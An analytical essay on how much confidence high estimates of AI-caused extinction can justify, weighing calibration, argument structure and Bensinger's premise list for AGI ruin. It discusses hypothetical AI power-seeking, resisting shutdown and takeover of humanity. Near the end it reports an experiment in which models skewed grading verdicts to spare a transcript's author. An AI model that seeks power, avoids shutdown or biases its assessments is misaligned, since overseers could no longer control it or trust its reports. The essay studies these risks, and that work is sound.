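# How confident can we be that AI will cause catastrophe? Judging high-probability doom claims that rest on many uncertain premises

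## What high-probability doom claims say, and what confidence means

People who work on artificial intelligence use "P(doom)" to mean the probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Publicly stated estimates range from under 1% to 99.99%. Those above about 90% are hard to assess because they rest on long arguments about machines that nobody has built yet. A reader who finds these arguments persuasive still has to decide how much confidence they justify.

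These numbers reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He rated the extinction risk from present chatbots as low but worried about what future AI that improves itself might lead to, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton considered 10% not unreasonable and thought it "very foolish"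 to assume 1%, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The most worried researchers put the probability well above 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, put the chance of ruin from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human mental ability) above 90% "in our lifetimes" when posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He added a footnote to correct people he had met who thought he was arguing from a small chance of enormous harm. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) states the book's full thesis, which is that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything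 like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Soares told the interviewer Mounk that superintelligence means an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. The book also gives a stricter definition, a system smarter than humanity collectively. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Behind most high estimates of the probability of doom is the fear that a misaligned superintelligence would have both the means and some reason to displace humanity.

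### What the figures refer to

These numbers are estimates of different outcomes, so they shouldn't be ranked on one scale, with Hubinger near the bottom and Soares near the top. As Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The choice of definition can more than double an estimate. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. Both numbers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a list on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

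Hinton's figures show how much a deadline matters. Fortune reported a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range for extinction within three decades. His newest figure is 10% for extinction within one decade. A steady 10% per decade compounds to about 27% over three, so unless most of the danger falls early, the newest figure implies a higher risk than the older ones, although it sounds like the lower end of their range. Hinton may have grown more worried, or he may not have meant the number to be used this way, since he has called all such estimates wild guesses. In 2024 he also said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, and that he quoted the lower range to allow for colleagues who think the danger is smaller. So even when the outcome and deadline are fixed, it matters whether a figure reflects only someone's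 own reading of the arguments or has been adjusted for other people's views.

The headline claims differ mainly in their conditions. The book's title is an if-then statement, and one can firmly believe it while expecting to survive. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence, once built, would kill everyone, and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century. Ignoring other causes of extinction, their credence in extinction this century is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Soares relies on this distinction in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, where he sees plenty of hope for survival because world leaders could decide to shut the work down. He still calls dying from AI his top guess. His 2022 figure, by contrast, was unconditional, and was above 90% even after he allowed for the chance that humanity avoids the alignment problem altogether. According to *AI poses 95%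 risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), his later figure of "at least 95%" for extinction applies only if current trends continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares dislike the single number for a related reason. One person may have a high P(doom) because they think the world mostly cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that mistaking the second view for the first could make the prediction self-fulfilling. They prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

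| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | all humans die | within ten years | Axios |
| Hinton, 2026 | about 10% | all humans die | within ten years | NDTV |
| Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | extinction | within three decades | The Conversation |
| Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | AI takes over | none stated | Fortune |
| Soares, 2022 | over 90% | ruin through misaligned AI | "our lifetimes", all things considered | So8res |
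| Soares, 2025 | at least 95% | extinction | if current trends continue | *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | future irreversibly messed up | within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind), 2023 | about 20% | her own death from AI | before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
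| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | no time limit | If Anyone Builds It |

Some of the spread in this table would disappear if everyone answered the same question, but not all of it. Hubinger and Soares are both considering misaligned superintelligence, and the difference between a ten-year horizon and a lifetime can't plausibly explain the whole gap between "over 10%" and "over 90%".

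### Credence, calibration and resilience

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If you are 70% sure that the corner shop is still open, your credence is 0.7, and you should think 70 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the shop is open. P(doom) is a credence held by a particular person with particular evidence, and two careful people can have different ones.

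Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Judging her calibration requires a record of many forecasts, since one wet day is almost no evidence. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, builds such records by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. So no record of correct doom forecasts can support a P(doom) of 90%.

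The third idea, resilience, is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence or arguments. Suppose you have tossed a coin a thousand times and got 500 heads. Your credence in heads on the next toss is 50%. It is also 50% for a bent coin from a joke shop that you have never tossed, if every possible bias seems equally likely to you. Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times running. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for updating when you start by treating every bias as equally likely, divides the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. Your credence rises to 511/1012, or 50.5%, for the tested coin and to 11/12, or 92%, for the bent one. Your credence for the tested coin was more resilient because it rested on a thousand earlier tosses.

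A 50% credence about an unknown technology is like a 50% credence about the bent coin. Christiano has said his own number might be 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% the day after. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to above 80% in two years, by his own account on the book authors' list. These changes don't show that either man reasoned badly. But Hendrycks's 20% was evidently not resilient, and it would have been a mistake to rely on it as if it were a measured quantity.

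A very high credence leaves less room for expecting to change one's mind. A consistent reasoner's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 50% can therefore fully expect next year's research to settle the matter, one way or the other. Someone at 95% has only 5% doubt today, so they can give at most a one-in-ten chance to evidence that would lower their credence to 50% or less. At 99.5%, which according to Kraus is the chance of death by AI that Yudkowsky once gave a *New York Times* columnist, the limit is one in a hundred. People with a P(doom) that high must also think it very unlikely that researchers will find strongly reassuring evidence in the coming years, though they seldom say so.

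### High, firm and well supported

In ordinary speech, "confident" can mean that someone's probability is high, that they hold it firmly, or that they have a strong argument for it. A person can easily have one of these without the others. A football supporter who is sure of victory every Saturday has a high probability and holds it firmly, but without a good argument. If you see lights on next door and are 90% sure that the neighbours are home, your probability is high and your reason is decent, but a text message from them at the airport would change your mind. With the well-tested coin, the probability is middling, but it is about as firm and well supported as a probability can be.

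Hubinger's estimate is low and probably not firmly grounded. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside heard it as something like an aircraft's failure rate. The same 10% means different things when an engineer bases it on tests of hundreds of parts and when a researcher chooses it because there are arguments on both sides.

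Soares makes a bolder claim. When Raskin asked him for the biggest flaw in the book's argument, he replied that it looked to him like "an easy, slam dunk argument", though he agreed that this did not amount to 100%. So he takes the probability to be high because the argument is strong. In 2022 he said that most of his remaining doubt came from two possibilities, that humanity might rapidly become far more competent about AI than it has been about other things, or that his whole model might be "way off-base for some reason". He told Raskin he would admit he had been wrong if a full superintelligence ran for five years and people were still alive, and his best guess was that a week would be enough to tell.

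That is a real commitment, and more than many forecasters offer, but the test can only begin once someone has built the thing that he thinks will kill everyone. Until then, evidence about the book's central claim has to be indirect, and how far it moves people depends on how they interpret it. Judging the claim therefore depends mostly on the strength of the argument, about which informed readers disagree. Kraus finds that what Soares calls easy depends on open questions that the book does not, and perhaps cannot, settle. Yudkowsky and Soares also recognise limits to confidence. Their website denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of the danger and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence". Going from 99.5% to 99.999% would cut the admitted chance of error from one in 200 to one in 100,000.

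### The same question at the low end

Someone who gives doom a 5% chance is 95% confident that it will not happen, and it is as fair to ask what could justify that confidence as to ask what could justify 95% confidence that it will. In an interview transcript on The Singju Post, Hinton describes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as sure that people will always stay in control and Yudkowsky as sure that they will not, and calls both positions extreme. LeCun has said that AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but also that any estimate is a wild guess.

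Low estimates also rest on premises. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that optimists trust companies to test and monitor their systems well enough, note that people fixed earlier threats such as the Y2K bug as they emerged, and expect even the strongest AI to need human hands in the physical world. Any of these premises could be wrong, and nobody can currently test them, or Soares's premises, against a superintelligence.

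Confidence that something won't happen doesn't always need as much justification as confidence that it will. You can be 99.9999% sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose without being overconfident, because you know how many tickets there are. When an event was improbable to begin with, you need little further evidence to be confident that it won't happen. Confident predictions of doom and of survival therefore carry equal burdens of proof only if neither side starts by assuming its conclusion, and the right starting point is disputed. Many sceptics treat extinction as an extraordinary event that needs extraordinary evidence. Soares thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous, so survival is the unlikely result that needs explaining. There is no equivalent of a ticket count to settle this disagreement. Hinton's "nobody knows" doesn't settle it in favour of a middling probability either,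 since ignorance about AI is no more reason to choose 10% than 50%.

That leaves the arguments themselves. The case for doom has many premises, most of which are hard to test before the event. How high a credence can such an argument support?

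## What makes an argument simple or messy

Soares calls the case for doom easy, while many of his critics find it complicated and speculative. They disagree partly because "simple" can describe several properties, and an argument can have some of them without the others.

### Four scales

A simple argument has few independent premises, precise terms and steps that people can check one by one. A messy argument has many independent premises, loosely defined terms, or steps that rest on judgement and are hard to test. Premises are independent if each could be false while the rest stayed true. A term is precise if people can agree on what it covers, as they can with "prime number" but often can't with "powerful". Arguments also differ in robustness. An argument is robust to the extent that its conclusion survives when a step turns out to be false.

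Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number is about as simple as arguments get. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. But the result must have some prime factor, so the list was missing a prime.

Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel will turn forever and drive a pump. An engineer answers that the wheel will stop, because it gives out energy without taking any in, and no machine can create energy.

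An analyst might make a messy argument that a country will invade its neighbour within two years. The analyst's reasons are that the country's president needs a victory, its army expects a quick win, the neighbour's allies won't fight, and peace talks have stalled.

| | Euclid's proof | Perpetual motion | War forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent premises | one or two facts about whole numbers | two: the law, and the absence of a hidden energy source | four or more |
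| Precision of terms | exact | exact, since energy is a measurable quantity | loose ("quick win", "won't fight") |
| Testability | anyone can check every step in minutes | physicists have tested the law for well over a century, and an inspector can open the machine | partial, and mostly after the event |
| If one step fails | the proof collapses | the argument collapses | war may still come by another route |

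The bottom row may be surprising because the proof is the most fragile of the three arguments, while the war forecast is both the messiest and the most robust. The proof's fragility does no harm because nobody seriously doubts any of its steps. Robustness matters most when the premises are doubtful. The war forecast is robust because a president who doesn't attack to win an election may still attack after a border clash.

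The engineer can know that the wheel will stop without knowing whether it uses magnets, falling weights or mercury. But the engineer does need to be sure that the law applies to this device and that nothing outside supplies it with energy. Clockmakers have built clocks that are wound by changes in air pressure. Someone who understood the physics but declared such a clock impossible would have overlooked its outside source of energy.

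### Short to state, hard to support

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) analyse an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from the premises. But "extremely powerful" has no unit of measurement, and the second premise contains most of what optimists and pessimists disagree about. Combining an argument's difficult steps into one premise makes it shorter, but all of those steps still have to be true.

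*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how much support a one-line premise may need. Instrumental convergence is roughly the idea that an AI will seek power whatever its goals are, because power helps with almost anything. Thorstad distinguishes several versions of this claim, which vary greatly in strength. The weakest is that power would help to achieve many different goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue power. The case for doom needs the even stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

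Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Their model agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. In Thorstad's illustration, it can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down for good. If shutdown is worth 3, the best states on the left are worth 2 and the best on the right are worth 1, the agent will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, it will go to the right-hand room instead. The theorem applies when one choice leaves open at least the same options as another, under some relabelling of the states. In that case, at least as many such swaps favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most ways of assigning the rewards favour avoiding it.

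Every term in the theorem is exact, and Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof. He objects to the step from the theorem to real AI. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most ways of assigning the rewards now favour Dreamland. If real systems would favour it too, the danger has an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the harmless states are much alike, then counting reward assignments is a poor guide to behaviour, and the theorem gives little reason to expect real systems to resist shutdown either. An agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if they were shuffled may be irrelevant.

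So an argument can contain a fully proved step and still be messy, if people need judgement to connect that step to the world. Thorstad shows that the leading defences of the strongest claim about power do not establish it. The claim may still be true, but his criticism should trouble anyone who treats it as obvious.

Speakers often leave such connecting steps out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks and effects from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 1,943 conclusions, with a median of five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise. The language models inferred these premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, so the exact share depends on the models' interpretation, although human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers.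 Guests stated more than 90% of their factual claims but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. In disputes about existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements.

Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. This is weak evidence that pessimism needs a more complicated argument because, as Koçak and colleagues suggest, pessimistic guests may have felt they had more to explain.

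One of the guests, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. His unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, but it has nothing to do with software, so the comparison doesn't make his conclusion equally certain. His argument has to rest on the record of software engineering and on the claim that one failure would be fatal, which may be good grounds for worry.

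It is easier to find a simple argument for a more modest conclusion. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that AI is likely to change life on Earth faster and more drastically than anything since our species began, and that rapid change is hard to steer when many powerful parties want different things, so the result could be terrible for humans. The paper deliberately draws no conclusion about how likely that is. Arguing that a terrible result is 95% likely, rather than just possible, takes further premises, and most of the mess comes from them.

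### Which outcome needs the long chain

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the strong conclusion is simple too. In MIRI's 2023 *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he answered people who hold that nobody can be confident about something as unpredictable as the future of AI. He wrote that the core concern "fits into a tweet". He argued that AI that can do science and engineering will probably far surpass humans at both, which will give it a decisive advantage. In his view, people aren't on track to learn how to aim such an AI at the goals they intend, and an AI with other goals will tend to seek control of all resources.

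Bensinger also quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, and that one can reject most of the detailed assumptions and still see this. Mowshowitz is claiming robustness, which would be worth much more than the brevity of Bensinger's tweet, since the two-premise argument is also short and was still not easy to support.

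Arguments of this kind can be excellent. If you drop a marble into an empty bath, you can predict that it will end up at the plughole even though you cannot predict its path, so objections to any particular path are irrelevant. But that confidence depends entirely on the shape of the bath, and someone who thinks the marble is on a level floor will not share it. Mowshowitz's claim, if correct, protects the doom argument against mistakes about *how* AI would take over. It does not help if the general claims in Bensinger's tweet are wrong, because those claims play the role of the bath's shape.

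Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger also quotes, noticed how this disagreement derails conversations. He had listened to a four-hour interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept telling Yudkowsky that his conclusion was "wild". Rabuck thinks that word combines "bad" with "complex", where a complex outcome is one that happens only if every event in a chain happens. Patel saw human extinction as the end of such a chain. Yudkowsky agreed that extinction would be bad but thought it was simple, since most paths lead there, and that survival was the complex outcome. Each man therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and needed to provide the extraordinary evidence. Rabuck's distinction also explains why Patel got so few interim predictions when he asked for them, since Yudkowsky could be confident about the outcome without knowing which path would lead to it.

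Academic philosophers have arrived at the same reversal. Debates about AI usually assume that humanity survives and ask what might go wrong. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) credits Cappelen and his co-authors with instead assuming destruction and asking what might save us. Soares reasons the same way when he lists the things that would all have to go right.

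Choosing a starting point or counting links doesn't settle how likely either outcome is. Bensinger concedes this with an example that weakens his own side's case. A rocket launch succeeds only if many things go right at once, yet NASA's launches usually succeed. Long chains hold when people understand and have tested each link. If survival needs a long chain, it is unlikely only to the extent that people don't know how to make the links hold. Rearranging the argument can't show how much they know, because that is a question about engineering and politics.

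### Zoellner's two-sentence test

Logan Zoellner, whose own P(doom) is between 2% and 20%, argues in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* that a strong argument takes a sentence or two, and that each claim in it is either self-evident or backed by evidence. He calls long lists of claims, many of them unsupported, "bad" arguments. The ones he calls "weak" run roughly as follows: AI will be powerful, powerful systems do unpredictable things, so AI could doom us all. He ignores the long lists completely, because he thinks a longer argument gives its author more chances to make a mistake, and people are so prone to cherry-picking that he could answer any hundred reasons for worry with a hundred reasons for hope.

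A list of reasons is evidence for a conclusion only to the extent that it would have been harder to write if the conclusion were false, and a motivated person can nearly always write one. But adding separate reasons, any one of which would be enough, strengthens an argument, whereas adding steps that must all hold weakens it. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss both kinds of argument for being long.

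Zoellner also starts from a number, the 13% given on the prediction site Manifold. He counts all the weak arguments together as one "bit" of evidence and arrives at 30%. But one bit doubles the odds, from 13 to 87 to 26 to 87, which is only 23%. Reaching 30% would take about a bit and a half. This error matters less than the starting point. A critic in the same discussion prefers to start from about 50%, because no species has ever created something smarter than itself and so there is nothing to compare with. The same bit would raise that critic's estimate to 67%. The whole difference between 23% and 67% comes from the starting point, which Zoellner asked his readers not to argue about.

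Another commenter objected that an argument's length depends on what the listener already accepts. A newcomer needs many more sentences than a colleague does, and some of those sentences only explain and add no premises. That seems right. Euclid's proof takes a few lines for a reader who knows what a prime is and perhaps a page for a child, and the longer version is no less certain. A third participant replied that leaving a premise out doesn't make it any truer. An argument's strength depends on how many premises it needs, stated or not, and how likely each one is. This counts against both sides, because it means Zoellner's word limit is the wrong measure and Bensinger's argument is no stronger for fitting in a tweet.

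Zoellner's demand for evidence is easier to defend than his demand for brevity. His example is nuclear power, which he thinks is expensive only because regulators require it to be as safe as possible. People can dispute that claim by asking what share of the cost comes from regulation, or whether some country has built reactors for less. The debate about AI doom often stops before anyone asks such questions. One critic told Zoellner it was "self-evidently true" that an advanced AI won't have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give AI any particular set of values. Another reader answered that a claim can't be self-evident if many people disagree with it.

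By Zoellner's standard, nobody is justified in being very confident of either doom or survival. One of Zoellner's critics agreed that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but added that the arguments for survival are no better. He compared the debate to asking, before anyone had invented the combustion engine, whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. They often can, depending on the boat and the driver.

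### Forces with no stated strength

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes one way an argument can look simpler than it is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay mostly about other matters, she suggests that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. On this reasoning, if there is some pressure for AI systems to become agents, they will become extreme agents almost at once, and if nobody can delay AI forever, then delaying it is worth nothing. She calls this a weak guess and "very possibly an unfair diagnosis", and she offers no survey of how common the habit is.

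*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) presents her more detailed case, which doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Doom arguments often begin with the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed, but goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat is goal-directed in a weak sense. A utility maximiser is the extreme case. It always takes the action that scores best on one fixed scale of value, so it has a reason to seize anything that could raise the score. Businesses will certainly pay for AI that pursues goals, but they may want a system that acts like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, which is very different from one that would manipulate everyone on Earth to increase Walmart's sales. The argument works only if the AI is a maximiser or close to one, and commercial pressure may produce only the more limited kind of system.

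Another supposed pressure is that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse than it could, so it has a reason to make them consistent and become more like a maximiser. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that it is confused about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. The agent acted on a real pressure, but its preferences are no more consistent than before.

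The same question of quantity applies to human values. Nobody can align an AI perfectly, but people's values also differ from one another's, so some difference must be tolerable. As Grace points out, nobody knows how much, and without knowing that, we can't conclude that imperfect alignment will lead to catastrophe.

The forces may still be strong, and a defender of the doom argument can fairly reply that they only need to be strong enough, not infinite. But a marble on a nearly flat tray stays where you put it because friction outweighs the slope, so you need to measure both to know whether it will roll. The claim that the forces are "strong enough" is likewise a premise about quantities, and the short version of the argument is short largely because it leaves that premise out.

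### Ngo, Yudkowsky and the hidden premise

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated these disagreements about simple ideas and complicated reality in 2021, in a text chat moderated by Soares. Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two, began with Yudkowsky's early writing, which had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves its own design and each improved version does the same. In the following decade, researchers got remarkable results largely by using bigger networks and more computer chips. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too much on a powerful abstraction and taken too little account of how abstractions get "messier" on contact with the real world.

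Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but disagreed with Ngo about what it was. He said it is a truism that the world is messy, and a useless one unless you can predict how the mess will change the outcome. Ngo replied that you can, because it moves the outcome away from whatever the abstraction implies. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that good abstractions still apply, with some minor deviations. He thought his mistake, when arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower progress, had been to concentrate on an interesting way for AI to gain ability and overlook a boring way that came first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The company's theory about serving users isn't wrong, but the company fails before the theory becomes relevant.

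Ngo thought this was mostly a difference of wording. Yudkowsky insisted that a wrong argument about the right subject and a right argument about the wrong subject are different mistakes, with different lessons. Ngo replied that anyone who uses an abstraction to forecast the future also assumes, usually without saying so, that "nothing else will break this abstraction or render it much less relevant". Once that premise is included, a right argument about the wrong subject becomes a wrong argument. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions aloud.

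The engineer with the wheel relies on a premise of the same kind, that the machine gets no energy from outside. An inspector can check this by taking the machine apart, but nobody can check in advance whether the next twenty years of AI research will bring a surprise. Yudkowsky's present case rests on what he calls consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for their expected results, and Ngo argued that it needs the hidden premise just as much as the old case did. Ngo added that if someone had told us in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, we should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to the danger, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

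Ngo's point is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecast less, but Yudkowsky was right that it is not, by itself, a reason to expect good news. The development he had overlooked made powerful AI easier to build and made nobody safer. He thought it entirely reasonable to expect another surprise before AGI, but he said that expecting one that happens to rescue us is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matches your ticket. When Ngo pressed him for the chance that an unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity, Yudkowsky said only that it was under 10%, and that it was so low largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle if one came.

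### Must a deep theory predict anything new?

Yudkowsky's view of consequentialism draws on expected utility theory, in which a rational agent weighs each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely it thinks it is. Ngo then asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said deep theories tend to explain things in unexpected areas, and it would be strange for one to support bold claims that nobody can check yet without offering any new insight into things people can already check.

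Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts things so familiar that nobody counts them as predictions. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans will enjoy sex. In his view, creatures could easily have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead, but sceptics miss this because the prediction matches what everyone already knew. He also took the Moon landings as strong evidence that planning towards outcomes carries over to entirely new problems, since human brains evolved for life on the savanna.

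Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts as some evidence for a theory, but he worried about how much. He argued that people have often greatly overestimated how strongly existing data supported a theory that fit it well, and that the best safeguard science has found is to make predictions before the results are in. Yudkowsky objected that there are only two major examples of general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone has already seen what both of them did. Ngo thought this shortage of examples made the lack of advance predictions a bigger problem.

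Yudkowsky is right that evidence doesn't become weaker just because it is old. If a theory makes known facts much more probable than its rivals do, those facts support it, whenever they were discovered. But people judge this fit after seeing the answer, and Ngo is right that they judge it badly. The familiar facts also favour expected utility theory only over theories in which people don't weigh outcomes at all. They are little help in deciding between Yudkowsky's view of future AI and Grace's competent manager, who also wants things and makes plans.

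Yudkowsky was more modest about how much confidence the theory warrants than his reputation suggests. If the question were about thermodynamics, he said, he could end the debate by calling the proposal a perpetual motion machine. He thought his position was closer to that of someone lost in a forest who has worked out roughly which way is north, and who should start walking, but not as confidently as someone with a detailed map. He added that good forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky political questions without any explicit theory. That is true, but we know they are well calibrated because they have answered hundreds of questions and their answers have been scored.

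The conversation did produce a few smaller forecasts. Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, and later softened this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and these now exist. We can't learn much from either forecast, because he held the first so loosely and the second ruled nothing out.

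Soares tried to find a forecast with more at stake. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was fairly confident that humanity would not spend long with AI that could do more than shallowly memorise patterns but could not yet make lethal plans, while much of Ngo's hope depended on such a period. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if such a period came, he wouldn't get to "yell at reality", because his model allowed it. But since his model allows both outcomes, neither would support it.

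In another of their conversations, Ngo asked whether GPT-3, an early large language model, was evidence against Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it. Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted between 2008 and 2015. If an advance prediction counts in favor of Amodei's view, then a view without any deserves less confidence than it would have with them. Ngo had been asking Yudkowsky to grant only this point.

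## The premises of the doom argument and how far each can be tested

People can test a theory's premises one by one even if it has made few advance predictions, but someone has to write them down first. The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a standard version of the case for AGI ruin, with explicit premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger wrote one in reply. He warned that people who expect ruin mostly reached that view by weighing many lines of evidence rather than by a neat deduction, and that his colleagues at MIRI might put the argument differently. His list is still easier to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which leaves some of its premises only partly explained, according to Collier in *More Was Possible*.

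The argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Bensinger calls such a system early if someone builds it within five years of the technology's invention. Slightly shortened, his argument runs:

1. As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
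2. As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. As a strong default, developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come before STEM-level AGI, then, given 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
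5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come in time.
6. So early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

The first two premises assume no breakthrough in alignment, and the third assumes none in alignment or coordination. The first rests on the idea that humans use resources an AI could use for other purposes, and might try to stop the AI.

The phrase "as a strong default" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify how many. Trains can run on time as a strong default and still sometimes be late, so a traveller who needs three trains to be on time is more likely to be delayed than one who needs only one. In the same way, a reader can accept all three defaults and still doubt the conclusion. Bensinger anticipated this objection and replied that he could either switch to probabilities or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation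 protects premise 4 but makes the first three harder to accept, because anyone who doubted that the defaults were jointly strong enough will now doubt that they are strong defaults.

The argument also assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Commenting on Soares's 2022 post, the forum writer titotal objected that Soares treated this as nearly certain and didn't list it as a premise. In Bensinger's version it is a few words at the end of premise 3. It should be a separate premise, because an AI could be a better scientist than anyone alive and still lose to eight billion people who control the power stations.

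### Would it seek power over people?

The premise about killing humans combines three claims: that these systems will pursue goals, that getting rid of humans would help achieve most goals, and that developers will find this incentive hard to remove. Bensinger uses "goal" loosely, to mean that a system steers towards some outcomes instead of others, which doesn't require it to be conscious or have a single fixed aim.

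*Book Review*, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. In a note added in 2026, the reviewer describes an Anthropic experiment that might be evidence that AIs do. Models graded transcripts after learning that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author "punished", and they gave a positive verdict about 74% of the time. When a positive verdict would bring the punishment, they gave one only 3% of the time. The models were apparently steering towards an outcome that nobody had asked them for, which supports the claim that AIs come to have goals. But that outcome was sparing someone, so the result doesn't support the further claim that an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone.

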